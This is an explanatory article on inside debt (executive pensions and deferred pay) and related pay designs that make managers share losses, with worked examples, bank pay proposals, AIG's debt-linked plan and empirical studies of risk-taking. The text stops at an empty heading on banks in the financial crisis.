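# Inside Debt and Other Pay Designs That Make Decision-Makers Share Catastrophic Losses

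## What does it mean to make a decision-maker share the downside?

Executives usually gain when a risky decision succeeds. A pay design makes them share the downside if they also lose money when the decision fails. The best-studied design of this kind is inside debt, which is money a company owes its own managers, such as a pension it has promised but not set aside. Managers may lose this money if the company fails. Other designs hold back part of a bonus for some years, make employees wait a long time for their shares, or require decision-makers to pledge their own savings. Economists first proposed inside debt to protect lenders. Interest in it grew after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when many commentators and regulators urged companies to defer more of their top executives' pay (Wei and Yermack 2010, *Deferred Compensation, Risk, and Company Value*).

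### Limited liability and risk-shifting

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. A person who buys shares for $1,000 can lose the $1,000, but the company's lenders have no claim on that person's house. Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* that this rule moves the underlying risk to creditors rather than removing it, and that creditors charge higher interest in return.

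Suppose a company owes its creditors 80 and must choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe project yields 100 for certain. The risky project yields either 140 or 40, with equal odds. The creditors collect up to 80 first, and the shareholders keep the rest. The example ignores interest and assumes that everyone cares only about average results.

| | Safe project | Risky, good outcome | Risky, bad outcome | Risky, on average |
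|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | 140 | 40 | 90 |
| Creditors, owed 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Shareholders | 20 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The risky project is worth less overall than the safe one, 90 against 100, but shareholders prefer it because it brings them 30 on average instead of 20. In the bad outcome, the company's assets fetch only 40 for its creditors (the recovery value), and the creditors absorb the whole shortfall. Their average payoff falls from 80 to 60. The shareholders gain 10 and the creditors lose 20, so together they lose 10. Economists call this risk-shifting, which means choosing a gamble that benefits shareholders or managers because others bear part of the loss.

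Jensen and Meckling compare the shareholders' position to playing poker with borrowed money while being liable for only a very small stake. They argue that no lender would put $100 million into a firm whose owner had invested $10,000. They also compare shares in an indebted company to a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a price fixed today. Shareholders in effect hold an option to buy the whole company by repaying its debt. The option gains value as the possible outcomes spread further apart, because its holder benefits from the high ones and can walk away from the low ones. In their illustration, the two projects have the same total value and differ only in spread, so risk-shifting merely transfers wealth from lenders to shareholders. In the example above, however, shareholders can gain even from a project that destroys value.

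Lenders can anticipate this. If they expect the owner to choose the risky project, they will pay only 60 for the company's promise of 80. The owner then has 60 in cash and shares worth 30, or 90 in all. If lenders trusted him to take the safe project, he would have 80 in cash and shares worth 20, or 100 in all. Their distrust therefore leaves him 10 worse off, which gives him a reason to accept a contract that restricts his choice. This reasoning depends on the people who would bear the losses setting a price beforehand, which people who never lent the company anything, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, do not do.

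### How ordinary executive pay adds to the problem

Large companies pay their chief executives mostly in forms that depend on the share price. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes the two most common forms in its guide *Questions Employees Should Ask About Stock Awards*. An employee stock option is a right to buy the employer's shares at a fixed price, called the exercise price, after a certain date. A restricted stock unit costs the employee nothing and turns into a share later. Both usually have to vest, which is when promised shares or pay become the employee's own. Vesting may require the employee to stay for some years or, more often for executives, the company to reach performance goals.

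Options are the standard example of convex pay, which rises with success faster than it falls with failure. Suppose the manager in the example holds an option on 1% of the shares, with an exercise price of 0.2, which is what those shares are worth under the safe project. Under the safe project, the option is worth nothing. Under the risky project, it is worth 0.4 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, or 0.2 on average. A manager paid only with this option has no financial reason to choose the safe project.

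The pull toward risk is not equally strong in all conditions. *Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a cautious manager paid a fixed salary and options. In the model, the manager takes the most risk in middling conditions, when a swing in the company's value could easily decide whether the options pay. The manager takes less risk when the company is doing very well, because there are gains to protect, and when it is doing very badly, because the options have little chance of paying whatever the manager does.

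Options have also become less common. Hylas and Sine (2025), in *Pulse on Pay*, report that 42% of companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms use them, down from 68% in 2012, while 95% now grant performance shares, whose number depends on meeting set goals. This shift may change incentives less than it seems to, because an ordinary share in an indebted company is itself convex pay. In the example, shareholders get 20 from the safe project, and the risky one gives them 40 more if things go well but only 20 less if they go badly.

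### Jensen and Meckling's question

If shares alone tempt managers to gamble with creditors' money, one remedy is to make the managers creditors too. A colleague, David Henderson, asked Jensen and Meckling why their analysis left out debt held by the manager, which they called "inside debt". Near the end of their paper, they wrote that they had not managed to fit the idea into their formal argument.

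They suggested that a manager hold the same fraction of the company's debt as of its shares. A manager with a tenth of the shares and no debt gets 2 from the safe project and 3, on average, from the risky one. A manager who also holds a tenth of the debt gets a tenth of whatever the company yields, which is 10 from the safe project and 9, on average, from the risky one. This manager gains nothing when value moves from creditors to shareholders, because the loss on the debt equals the gain on the shares.

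To explain why large companies did not seem to do this, Jensen and Meckling guessed that managers already held debt in some respects. A salary resembles a loan repaid in instalments, and it may stop if the company goes bankrupt and the creditors dismiss the manager. They could not say how much debt a salary was equivalent to. They also thought that a manager with too much debt relative to shares would want to run the company too cautiously, at the shareholders' expense, and that stock options might correct this.

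Later researchers turned the suggestion into a measurement, the relative leverage ratio, which is a manager's own debt-to-equity ratio in the company divided by the company's debt-to-equity ratio. The example company under its safe project has debt of 80 and shares worth 20, a ratio of 4. If it owes its manager 4 and the manager holds shares worth 1, the manager's ratio is also 4, so the relative leverage ratio is 1, which is Jensen and Meckling's balance point. A manager tends to favour the creditors when the relative leverage ratio is above 1 and the shareholders when it is below 1. Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, the main formal treatment, conclude that 1 is typically not the right target.

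### Four families of design

Debt is only one way to expose a manager to loss. The designs fall into four families.

| Design | What is at risk | When the person loses it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-like pay (inside debt) | Pension and deferred pay that the company still owes | The company cannot pay its debts | Nobody judges the manager; bankruptcy law divides what is left |
| Bonus banks and deferral with forfeiture | Bonuses awarded but not yet paid | Later losses or misconduct come to light | A formula, or the board |
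| Long vesting | Shares promised but not yet the employee's own | The share price falls, or the employee leaves early | The stock market and the terms of the award |
| Personal bond | The decision-maker's own money | A defined harm occurs | Whoever the bond names, such as a court or regulator |

Deferral means paying part of a reward years after the work that earned it. Suppose a trader earns a $300,000 bonus and receives $100,000 now and the rest over the next two years. If the trades turn out to have hidden a loss, the employer may cancel the remaining $200,000. Reducing or canceling deferred pay before the company pays it out is called malus. Taking back pay already received, such as the first $100,000, is called clawback, and it is harder because the trader may have spent the money. A bonus bank is an account that holds part of past bonuses, from which the company routinely deducts later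 losses before paying anything out.

Forfeitable pay was used to discipline people before modern banking had bonus rules. Jensen and Meckling mention work by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler on law enforcement officers. An officer close to retirement has little to fear from dismissal unless misconduct would also mean losing an unvested pension.

A personal bond goes further because it is the decision-maker's own money, pledged in advance and forfeited if a defined harm occurs. The event or finding that causes someone to forfeit pay or a bond is called the trigger, and its wording in the contract matters a great deal. Bankruptcy is a clear trigger but a crude one, because a careful manager whose company fails through bad luck loses as much as a reckless one. A trigger such as "misconduct" or "serious harm" is better targeted, but somebody has to investigate and decide whether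 it has occurred, and that may be the board that appointed the manager.

All four families are limited by what one person owns. A manager with $2 million who causes $500 million of harm is judgment-proof, meaning that the manager has too little wealth to pay for the harm. The threat of $500 million in damages therefore deters such a manager no more than the threat of $2 million. A bond ensures that the $2 million is available to pay damages, but it cannot increase the amount.

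### Unfunded pensions and deferred pay

Managers rarely buy their company's bonds. Their inside debt consists of pensions and deferred pay. The most important form in the United States is the supplemental executive retirement plan, or SERP, a pension for senior managers on top of the ordinary staff scheme. Sundaram and Yermack (2005), in *Pay Me Later*, describe the usual formula. The company multiplies the executive's average salary and bonus over the last three or five years by years of service and by a factor between about 0.015 and 0.020, often capping the pension at 50% or 60% of average pay. An executive with average pay of $3 million, 30 years of service and a factor of 0.016 would receive $1.44 million a year for life. By the time Jack Welch retired as head of General Electric, the company owed him $170 million in pension and deferred pay.

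These promises are usually unfunded. The IRS's *Nonqualified Deferred Compensation Audit Technique Guide* (2024) defines an unfunded arrangement as one in which the employee has only the employer's "mere promise to pay". The employer may set money aside in a rabbi trust, but its creditors can still reach that money if the employer becomes insolvent. Executives' pensions are left exposed in this way for tax reasons. An executive may owe income tax immediately on a pension that creditors can't reach, but can defer the tax on an exposed pension until it is paid out. The rules also penalise trusts that reserve the money for executives once the company's finances deteriorate. The incentive this exposure creates is therefore largely a by-product of tax planning.

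Some executives have tried to avoid sharing creditors' losses in bankruptcy. Sundaram and Yermack note that the heads of Delta Air Lines and of American Airlines' parent company lost their jobs in 2003–04 after disclosing bankruptcy-proof trusts for themselves and other top managers.

A manager's place in that queue depends on seniority, the order in which claims on a failed company are paid. Unfunded pensions rank with other unsecured debts. In the example's bad outcome, the company has 40 to cover debts of 80. If all creditors rank equally, each recovers half of what they are owed. If secured lenders have first claim on all 40, they take everything and the manager's pension is worth nothing.

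Deferred pay is a looser kind of debt, in which an executive agrees to take part of this year's salary or bonus later, often at retirement, and in effect lends the money to the company. Wei and Yermack explain that these accounts may earn a fixed return, or their value may follow a menu of investment funds or the company's own stock, and that some firms permit early withdrawal. Anantharaman, Fang and Gong (2014), in *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, conclude that not all debt-like pay binds a manager equally. A manager whose account tracks the share price still has a shareholder's incentives, and one who can withdraw the money early has little reason to fear a distant failure.

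### What companies disclosed in 2007

For thirty years after Jensen and Meckling's paper, few people knew how much inside debt executives held. US companies published a grid of annual pension amounts by pay level and years of service, without naming anyone, so readers had to work out each executive's pension themselves. Companies disclosed little about deferred pay beyond any unusually high interest it earned. Sundaram and Yermack used the grids to work out the pensions of chief executives at 237 large companies from 1996 to 2002, and found a pension in 77% of cases.

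In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, changed its rules on disclosing executive pay. It first proposed that companies show what each executive would receive annually on retirement. Commenters objected that companies could manipulate such figures, and the final rule, in the Federal Register (2006), instead requires companies to report the present value of the pension each named executive has already earned and the balance of each deferred-pay account. The rules applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2006, so the first large set of figures appeared in the spring of 2007.

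Wei and Yermack found that more than two-thirds of the chief executives in ExecuComp, a standard database of executive pay, held inside debt. The mean was $5.7 million, and seven held over $100 million. Treasury & Risk's *the golden years will still be golden for some* (2007) reported an early count by the Corporate Library, a watchdog group, which found that about 258 heads of S&P 500 companies stood to receive about $2.6 billion in pensions, or $10.1 million each. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Big Company CEOs Fare Best with Pensions*, the same group found that almost three-quarters of S&P 500 chief executives were eligible for a supplemental executive retirement plan (SERP), compared with only a quarter of those at small companies.

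Most of these executives still held far more in shares and options than in inside debt. Wei and Yermack studied 244 companies with traded bonds whose chief executives held some inside debt, and found that the median executive had 17 cents of it for every dollar of shares and options. Even so, 29% had a higher personal debt-to-equity ratio than their company, and so a relative leverage ratio above 1. Age accounts for part of the variation, since pensions grow with service. In Sundaram and Yermack's earlier sample, which counted only pensions, the average ratio of pension to equity rose from about 0.05 for chief executives in their late forties to 0.27 for those aged 61 to 65.

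PLANADVISER's *NQDC Plan Participation Hits New Heights* reports an industry survey in which 69.8% of eligible executives took part in deferred-pay plans in 2025, up from 61.2% a year earlier. Participation alone is a poor measure of how much of the downside executives share, because an executive may hold the account in company stock or in a fund unrelated to the employer's debts.

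## How does owing a manager money change what the manager will risk?

Jensen and Meckling suggested that a manager hold equal fractions of a company's shares and debt, but a smaller amount of debt can be enough to prevent risk-shifting. Suppose the manager in the running example owns a fraction e of the shares and a fraction d of the debt, and the manager's debt ranks equally with everyone else's. The shares are worth 20 under the safe project and 30, on average, under the risky one. The debt is worth 80 and 60. The manager's holdings are therefore worth:

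- 20e + 80d under the safe project
- 30e + 60d, on average, under the risky project

If a manager owns a fraction e of the shares and a fraction d of the debt, the risky project gains the manager 10e on the shares and loses the manager 20d on the debt. The manager therefore prefers the safe project when 20d exceeds 10e, or when d exceeds e/2. A manager with 1% of the shares needs just over 0.5% of the debt to prefer the safe project. The relative leverage ratio here is d/e, so the manager's choice changes at a ratio of 0.5, well below 1.

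### Why the size of the loss matters

Suppose the risky project's bad outcome is 10 instead of 40. Shareholders get nothing in either case, so the gamble is still worth 30 to them, but the creditors' average payoff falls from 60 to 45. By choosing the risky project, the manager now gives up 35d to gain 10e, and so prefers the safe project when d exceeds about 0.29e. A smaller debt holding is therefore enough to make the manager refuse a gamble that would destroy more.

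Earlier economists had proposed a simpler design, a bonus paid only if the company stays solvent. A manager with a fraction e of the shares and a bonus of B gets 20e + B from the safe project and an average of 30e + B/2 from the risky one. The safe project therefore pays the manager more on average when B exceeds 20e. This threshold is the same whether the bad outcome is 40 or 10, because the bonus does not depend on what creditors recover. The table shows the choices of a manager who owns 1% of the shares.

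| The manager also has | Gamble with a bad outcome of 40 | Gamble with a bad outcome of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A solvency bonus of 0.15 | Takes it | Takes it |
| A solvency bonus of 0.25 | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| 0.4% of the debt | Takes it | Refuses it |
| 0.6% of the debt | Refuses it | Refuses it |

Edmans and Liu rest much of their case for inside debt on the fact that its value depends both on whether the company fails and on how much creditors recover if it does. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, explains that a manager loses a solvency bonus whether bondholders get back 80 cents on the dollar or 10.

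The difference matters most when failure is close. Suppose the company's assets have shrunk to 70 while it still owes 80. A manager who owns only shares has nothing left to lose and may risk everything on a recovery, which Edmans calls gambling for resurrection. His example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, whose managers hid its problems in the hope that a gamble would succeed before anyone noticed. A solvency bonus creates the same incentive, because the manager will now receive it only if a gamble succeeds. A manager who holds debt still has a claim on the remaining 70, which a failed gamble would reduce.

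### Effort, and why equal fractions are usually inefficient

Pay also has to motivate managers to work, and debt often does this poorly. Under the safe project, the company can already repay its lenders in full. If extra work raises its value from 100 to 101, the whole gain goes to the shareholders.

Suppose the board wants to give the manager a package worth 1. If the package is 1% of the shares (worth 0.2) and 1% of the debt (worth 0.8), the extra work earns the manager 0.01. If it is instead 1.6% of the shares (worth 0.32) and 0.85% of the debt (worth 0.68), the extra work earns 0.016, which is 60% more, and the manager would still refuse the original gamble. Putting the whole package into shares would raise the reward to 0.05, but the manager would then take the gamble. This is why Edmans and Liu conclude that giving managers equal fractions of the shares and debt is typically inefficient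 and that a tilt toward shares is usually better.

In the model, two conditions favour tilting a manager's pay toward debt. The first is that the manager's effort does a lot to raise the recovery value. If careful record-keeping would let a failed company's assets fetch 50 instead of 40, the creditors collect the entire gain, and a manager who owns only shares has no financial reason to bother. The second is that bankruptcy is likely. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the model implies that young, growing firms should pay managers mainly in shares and that heavily indebted companies should include more debt in managers' pay. The magazine cites leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a mature company largely with borrowed money, as a case that suits debt.

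Edmans also argues that a mix of shares and debt is self-balancing and "runs on auto-pilot". For example, a manager might own 4% of the example company's shares and 1% of its debt, with each holding worth 0.8. If the company's value falls from 100 to 85, the shares are worth only 0.2 and the debt still 0.8, so most of the manager's wealth is in debt just when creditors are in danger. However, the manager's choice between projects depends on the fractions of the shares and debt owned, which stay at 4% and 1%. With these fractions, the manager would take the original gamble, which is worth 1.8 to them on average, against 1.6 for the safe project.

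### Seniority

So far the manager's debt has ranked equally with the lenders' debt. Suppose instead that the manager recovers a fraction r of its face value in the bad outcome, whatever the lenders get. The gamble then costs the manager 40d(1 − r) on average, and the manager prefers the safe project when d exceeds e/(4(1 − r)). As r approaches 1, the debt needed grows without limit.

| The manager's claim in bankruptcy | Debt needed if the bad outcome is 40 | Debt needed if the bad outcome is 10 |
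|---|---|---|
| Fully protected | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| Ranks equally with lenders | More than 0.5e | More than 0.29e |
| Ranks below all lenders | More than 0.25e | More than 0.25e |

A fully protected pension does not discourage the gamble. Colonnello, Curatola and Hoang (2014), in *Executive Compensation Structure and Credit Spreads*, include this effect in a model of a manager who receives a salary, shares and inside debt and can change the company's risk continuously. In the model, a manager without inside debt either keeps the company solvent or lets it collapse completely. A manager with unsecured inside debt keeps the company exactly at the edge of solvency in many middling conditions, and lets it fail only when conditions get much worse. This manager takes less risk in bad times than one without inside debt, and more in good times.

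The model predicts that inside debt lowers credit spreads, the extra interest lenders charge for default risk, only if that debt is unsecured. In this analysis, seniority depends on practice as well as law, because a powerful manager may divert cash to save a pension that formally ranks low. The model also assumes that the manager is not strongly averse to risk, so the results may not apply to very cautious executives.

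Managers may also weaken the link between their deferred pay and the company's shares without improving their legal position. *Abandon ship* models managers who choose how to invest their deferred pay. It predicts that they will weaken this link in bad times, and that those who do will then take more risk.

### A claim that ranks last

If protection weakens inside debt, perhaps the manager's claim should rank below the lenders'. *Inside Debt and Managerial Risk Taking* (Zhao, Pawlina and Wojakowski) reaches roughly this conclusion by comparing two pay packages in a numerical model. Both include shares, but one adds a fraction of the company's debt and the other adds a fixed wage that the company pays at the end, after repaying its lenders. Suppose the company owes its lenders 76 and its manager 4, and fails with assets worth 40. Ignoring bankruptcy costs, the manager collects 2 with inside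 debt and nothing with the wage.

Because of the harsher treatment, the wage restrains the manager better than inside debt does in most of their cases. Inside debt reduces the manager's risk-taking only when the company's risk is easy to change, which they think may be true of large banks. It draws more effort than the wage only from a highly skilled manager, who can do a lot for a company that is already failing. Shareholders also respond to the manager's caution by having the company borrow more, so in most scenarios the company becomes riskier overall.

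The word "wage" is slightly misleading here, because a manager who has already spent an ordinary monthly salary cannot lose it in a bankruptcy. The wage in this model is closer to a deferred payment that ranks last. Colonnello and colleagues assume instead that salary survives bankruptcy, and they conclude that higher salaries go with higher credit spreads. The two models reach different conclusions about salary because one ranks it last in bankruptcy and the other ranks it first. Zhao and colleagues mainly show that a company should rank its managers' deferred pay below its lenders' claims.

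The last row of the table shows the drawback of that ranking. A claim that becomes worthless as soon as lenders lose anything works just like a solvency bonus, so the manager has no reason to limit the damage once failure is certain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the wage may discourage work in a failing company. The extra borrowing is a separate problem that a manager's contract cannot solve, so lenders or regulators would have to limit how much the company may owe.

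### Excessive caution and complexity

The example can also show the excessive caution that Jensen and Meckling expected from a manager with too much inside debt. Suppose a different risky project yields either 170 or 40, with equal odds. It is worth 105 on average, more than the safe 100, with 45 going to the shareholders and 60 to the creditors. The manager gains 25e and loses 20d by choosing it, so a manager whose d is above 1.25e turns it down. If the company only ever faced these two risky projects, any d between 0.5e and 1.25e would lead to the right choice both times. A board cannot know in advance which projects will come up, so it cannot calculate the range this precisely.

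The range also moves as the company changes. Alces and Galle (2012), in *The False Promise of Risk-Reducing Incentive Pay*, describe "legacy costs". A company may still owe its chief executive a large pension after it has repaid its lenders, and the executive's incentives then match no one else's. They add that creditors differ in how much risk they will accept and how well they can watch managers, so creditors do not share a single interest. A company would have to keep adjusting the mix, but pensions are hard to reverse.

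They also doubt that managers respond to such finely tuned pay at all. Drawing on behavioural economics, they argue that people cannot keep weighing how each decision affects several kinds of pay, so managers will fall back on mental shortcuts, which may make all their decisions worse. They found relatively little evidence in their own data that companies choose inside debt to suit their borrowing, and they infer that boards have not found it useful.

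The inference from boards' behaviour is weak, because companies left these pensions exposed largely for tax reasons and few boards tried to design them as incentives. The objection about complexity is stronger, but it applies more to some packages than to others. A manager who owns the same small fraction of every security the company has issued only needs to ask whether a decision makes the whole company worth more. Edmans and Liu show that equal fractions give up some reward for effort, but they are easy to understand. A package that tries to balance effort, seniority and the likelihood of bankruptcy gets closer to the theoretical best but requires more of the manager's attention.

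### A basket of a bank's securities

After the financial crisis, several proposals, mostly for banks, aimed to create such incentives deliberately. Bebchuk (2009), in *Written Testimony Submitted by Professor Lucian A. Bebchuk*, gave a US congressional committee the example of a bank with $100 of assets. Depositors provide $90, the bank's bondholders provide $4, and a parent company owns the remaining $6. The parent has borrowed $2, so its shares are worth $4. If the bank pays its manager in the parent's shares, the manager bears no loss beyond the first $4. Options on those shares make the incentive even more lopsided.

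A bet with an even chance of gaining $6 or losing $10 loses $2 on average. A manager with 1% of the parent's shares would still profit on average, gaining 6 cents or losing 4. Bebchuk proposed tying pay to a fixed percentage of the common shares, the preferred shares (which receive dividends before common shares do) and the bonds of both companies. If that basket is worth $10, a manager paid with 1% of it would gain 6 cents or lose 10, and would refuse the bet.

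Losses above $10 still fall on depositors or on the government that guarantees their money. Bebchuk therefore suggested also linking pay to a measure of what a future bailout might cost the government.

*Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) develops the argument, which implies that some of the first reforms after the crisis moved managers' incentives in the wrong direction. Congress required banks that had taken rescue money to pay bonuses in restricted stock and to let shareholders vote on pay. Both rules tie managers more closely to shareholders, who may gain from risks when the government would cover the losses. Bebchuk therefore wanted bank regulators to oversee the structure of pay, but not its amount.

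### Linking pay to the price of default insurance

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to repay, and its price, the spread, rises when traders think default is more likely. Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2010), in *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, propose that a bank executive's pay should fall as the bank's spread rises. In the running example, the risky project has a 50% chance of a loss of 40 on the debt, so insurance on the whole debt is worth 20 under that project and nothing under the safe one. A manager who owns 1% of the shares, and whose pay falls by 1% of any rise in the cost of this insurance, would gain 0.1 on the shares by choosing the risky project but lose 0.2 in pay.

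Their full formula has three parts: a fixed wage, an amount that rises with the share price, and an amount that rises as the spread falls below a benchmark. The best ratio of the weight on the spread to the weight on the shares is 1 + R, where R is the interest rate lenders would charge if the bank took the right amount of risk. At a 5% rate, the ratio is 1.05. Since the bank must repay 1 + R for each dollar borrowed, this ratio makes the manager bear the same fraction of lenders' expected losses as of shareholders' gains, which is another form of Jensen and Meckling's equal fractions. The model does not let managers choose how hard to work. Edmans and Liu's model does, which is why they departed from equal fractions.

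Traders reprice the insurance every day, so the executive's pay can respond the same year, without waiting for a bankruptcy or for retirement. Bolton and colleagues argue that this makes the scheme cheaper than deferral, because executives value delayed money less. The company also doesn't have to decide the maturity, seniority and tax treatment of a bond it gives to an employee.

The scheme depends on traders noticing the danger. At 18 large US institutions, the market value of shares relative to assets began to fall in late 2006, but spreads did not start rising until the second quarter of 2007. Over the following year the average spread rose from about 0.2% to 2.8% of the insured debt. Bolton and colleagues suggest measuring each bank's spread against the average for all banks. They also say the scheme would have stopped banks from paying oversized bonuses in 2008 and 2009, but this conflicts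 with their suggestion, because if every bank becomes riskier at once, a bank with an average spread sees no change in its bonuses.

They also tested whether traders believe that debt-like pay reduces risk, using the first disclosures of pensions and deferred pay in 2007. Among 27 banks, spreads fell more where the chief executive held more of this pay relative to shares. The drop was 2.6% larger at banks with above-median deferred pay, while pensions alone made no clear difference. The sample was too small to control for differences between banks, and the result concerns traders' expectations rather than what the executives later did.

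Bolton and colleagues do not expect shareholders to adopt the scheme voluntarily. Shareholders could promise it to lenders, then quietly change the contract once the bank had borrowed the money. Deposit insurance is another obstacle, because a bank that pays a premium fixed in advance can take more risk at the insurer's expense. They also considered lenders who underestimate the risk, and in the version published in 2015 they point to rare, severe risks that nobody outside the bank can observe. They conclude that regulators may have to require the scheme.

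### AIG's debt-linked pay

The insurer American International Group (AIG) put a version of these ideas into practice after the US government rescued it. Under AIG's *Long-Term Performance Units Plan* (2010), each unit was initially worth $1,000, made up of $800 of the company's junior debt and $200 of its common shares. InsuranceNewsNet's *AIG Links Executive Pay to Company Debt* reported that the plan covered the company's 25 highest-paid executives and that Kenneth Feinberg, the official who oversaw pay at rescued companies, had approved it. One of them, named Moor in a company filing, was to receive $5 million a year in such pay. The units vested immediately, and AIG was to pay them out in cash in three equal yearly instalments.

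Executives held an unsecured promise to pay them the debt's market price on the payment date, rather than the debt itself, so they could lose money long before any default. If the junior debt fell by a fifth and the shares by half, a $1,000 unit would be worth $740. To stop executives from avoiding such losses, AIG cancelled the units of anyone who traded the debt or hedged against a fall in its price.

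Whether an 80/20 split between debt and equity tilts a manager heavily toward debt depends on how much the company has borrowed. Bolton and colleagues put debt at about 40% of the average non-financial firm's funding and at 90% or more for financial firms. The split gives the manager a debt-to-equity ratio of 4. Dividing that by the firm's own ratio gives a relative leverage ratio of about 6 at a typical non-financial firm, but only 0.44 at a financial firm with 90% debt.

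The plan also dealt with the legacy costs that Alces and Galle describe. The debt part of each unit would turn into shares 90 days after AIG recovered. The plan counted AIG as recovered once either the US Treasury had exchanged at least 75% of its preferred securities for common shares or AIG's publicly held shares were worth more than 10% of its total assets. This follows the logic of Edmans and Liu's model, in which debt suits a company close to failure and shares suit a healthy one.

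The executives' debt may have turned into shares less than eleven months after the plan began. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, a recapitalisation on 14 January 2011 left all the government's support in common shares and preferred interests. If that met the Treasury condition, as it appears to have done, the debt converted in mid-April 2011.

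## Do firms whose executives hold more inside debt take less risk?

Companies whose executives hold more inside debt take less risk on most measures that researchers have tried. It is harder to tell whether the debt makes managers careful or whether careful managers in safe companies end up holding more of it. Most of the evidence comes from the ordinary pensions and deferred pay that US companies have had to disclose since 2007. AIG's plan covered 25 people for less than a year, which is too little to show whether debt-linked pay changes behaviour.

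### Distance to default

Sundaram and Yermack ran the first large test before the disclosure rules existed, using the pensions they had worked out for chief executives at 237 companies. For each company they estimated the distance to default, the number of standard deviations its assets would have to fall before it defaulted. Suppose a company has assets of 100 that typically move by 10 in a year, and it defaults if they fall to 70. Its distance to default is 3, about the average in the sample.

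The distance to default was 0.3 to 0.4 greater when the chief executive's relative leverage ratio was above 1, as it was in about 13% of the observations. If yearly changes in company value followed a bell curve, increasing the distance from 3 to 3.35 would cut the chance of default from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 2,500. Real companies default more often than a bell curve implies, so the measure is more useful for ranking companies by risk than for estimating their chance of default.

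A different version of the test gives a much smaller effect. When the ratio of a chief executive's pension to his shares and options rose by 1, the distance to default rose by about 0.14. Few executives see a change that large, and the usual rise in the ratio from an executive's late forties to early sixties would add only 0.03 to the distance to default.

The effect seems to come from a minority of executives with very large pensions. Companies that owed their chief executives the most had more credit rating upgrades and invested less, but Sundaram and Yermack found neither pattern statistically significant across the whole sample. They also expected managers with large pensions to pay out less to shareholders, since dividends leave less cash for creditors. That link weakened and lost statistical significance once they accounted for the executives' shares and options.

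### What investors did when they learned of the holdings

The 2007 disclosures allowed a sharper test. Executives had built up their inside debt over many years, but investors learned its size only when each company filed its annual statement to shareholders. Wei and Yermack (2009), in *Stockholder and Bondholder Reactions To Revelations of Large CEO Inside Debt Holdings*, tracked the shares of 231 companies and 911 of their bonds around those dates, most of them in March 2007. They compared each security's two-day return with the return predicted from general market movements.

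Bond prices rose when the chief executive was revealed to have a relative leverage ratio above 1, and fell when the ratio was below 1. Among companies above 1, share prices fell more when the ratio was higher, and shareholders lost more than bondholders gained. Investors apparently expected these managers to be too cautious, as Jensen and Meckling had feared. When the ratio was high, share and bond prices also fluctuated less over the next 90 days than over the previous 90. The published version, *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (Wei and Yermack, 2011), adds that the prices of default insurance and traded options moved similarly.

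The study's main strength is its timing. Before the disclosures, the ratio had no significant link with the interest that bondholders demanded, after allowing for each company's debt, credit rating and share-price volatility. Afterwards, a high ratio was linked to lower interest, and this was still true in August 2007. If safe companies merely happened to have executives with large pensions, the link should have appeared long before March, because investors could already see which companies were safe. It appeared only after the disclosures, so investors were reacting to the news about pay.

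The study therefore shows what investors expected managers to do, which may differ from what managers did. Most of the bond prices are also dealers' quotes, because corporate bonds seldom trade. The filings contained other news, such as nominations of new directors, so Wei and Yermack read all 231 and allowed for nine kinds of announcement. In this draft, 45% of the chief executives had a ratio above 1, compared with 29% in Wei and Yermack's 2010 version. Such a wide gap suggests the share depends heavily on how researchers value the holdings or choose the companies.

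Company insiders seem to view inside debt more favorably than the stock market did. Brisker, Outlaw and Smith (2024), in *How Corporate Insiders Perceive CEO Inside Debt*, found that insiders bought more of their own company's shares when its chief executive held more inside debt relative to equity. The link was stronger at companies in financial distress, where inside debt is most valuable according to Edmans and Liu's theory. It appeared only in trades that seemed to be based on information about the company, not in routine ones. These purchases suggest that insiders think inside debt is good for shareholders, but they do not measure risk.

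### Investment, borrowing and a troublesome ratio

Cassell, Huang and colleagues, in *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment*, found that companies whose chief executives held more inside debt later had less volatile share prices. These companies also spent less on research and development, borrowed less, spread their business across more activities and kept more of their assets in forms that are easy to sell. Li, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Adjusted Inside Debt*, found similar results for share-price volatility. They then valued each executive's inside debt at what the executive could expect to collect, allowing for default. This improved the fit slightly overall, and more clearly among companies with poor credit.

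The result on borrowing is less reliable than the others because researchers' measure of inside debt depends partly on how much the company borrows. In the earlier example, the company owes the manager 4 and he has shares worth 1. His relative leverage ratio is 1 when the company has debt of 80 and shares worth 20, but the same holdings would give him a ratio of 4 if the company had debt of 50 and shares worth 50. Companies that borrow less will therefore tend to show higher ratios even if inside debt has no influence on anyone. *CEO's Inside Debt and Dynamics of Capital Structure* (Brisker and Wang, 2017) makes this criticism and notes that Cassell and colleagues advised caution about their own borrowing result.

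Brisker and Wang avoided the problem by measuring inside debt as a share of the chief executive's own pensions, deferred pay, shares and options, which leaves the company's debt out of the calculation. They followed US companies from 2007 to 2013 and allowed for lasting differences between them. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the share went with a debt ratio 1.7 percentage points lower, so inside debt is still linked to lower borrowing under this fairer measure.

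They read this as a cost to shareholders, because they estimate that more than 80% of the companies already borrowed less than shareholders wanted. When the chief executive held more inside debt, companies with too little debt moved more slowly toward the level shareholders wanted, and companies with too much moved faster. Companies adjusted fastest overall when inside debt's share of the executive's holdings was about a tenth of the company's debt ratio, which would be 3% of holdings at a company with a debt ratio of 30%.

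Brisker and Wang define a company's desired level of borrowing as what it would borrow if institutions owned all its shares and its chief executive held no inside debt. Because they found that companies borrow less when their chief executives hold more inside debt, this definition guaranteed that inside debt would appear to push companies below the desired level. Their work is therefore good evidence that managers with inside debt borrow less, but weaker evidence that they borrow too little.

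### Banks in the financial crisis

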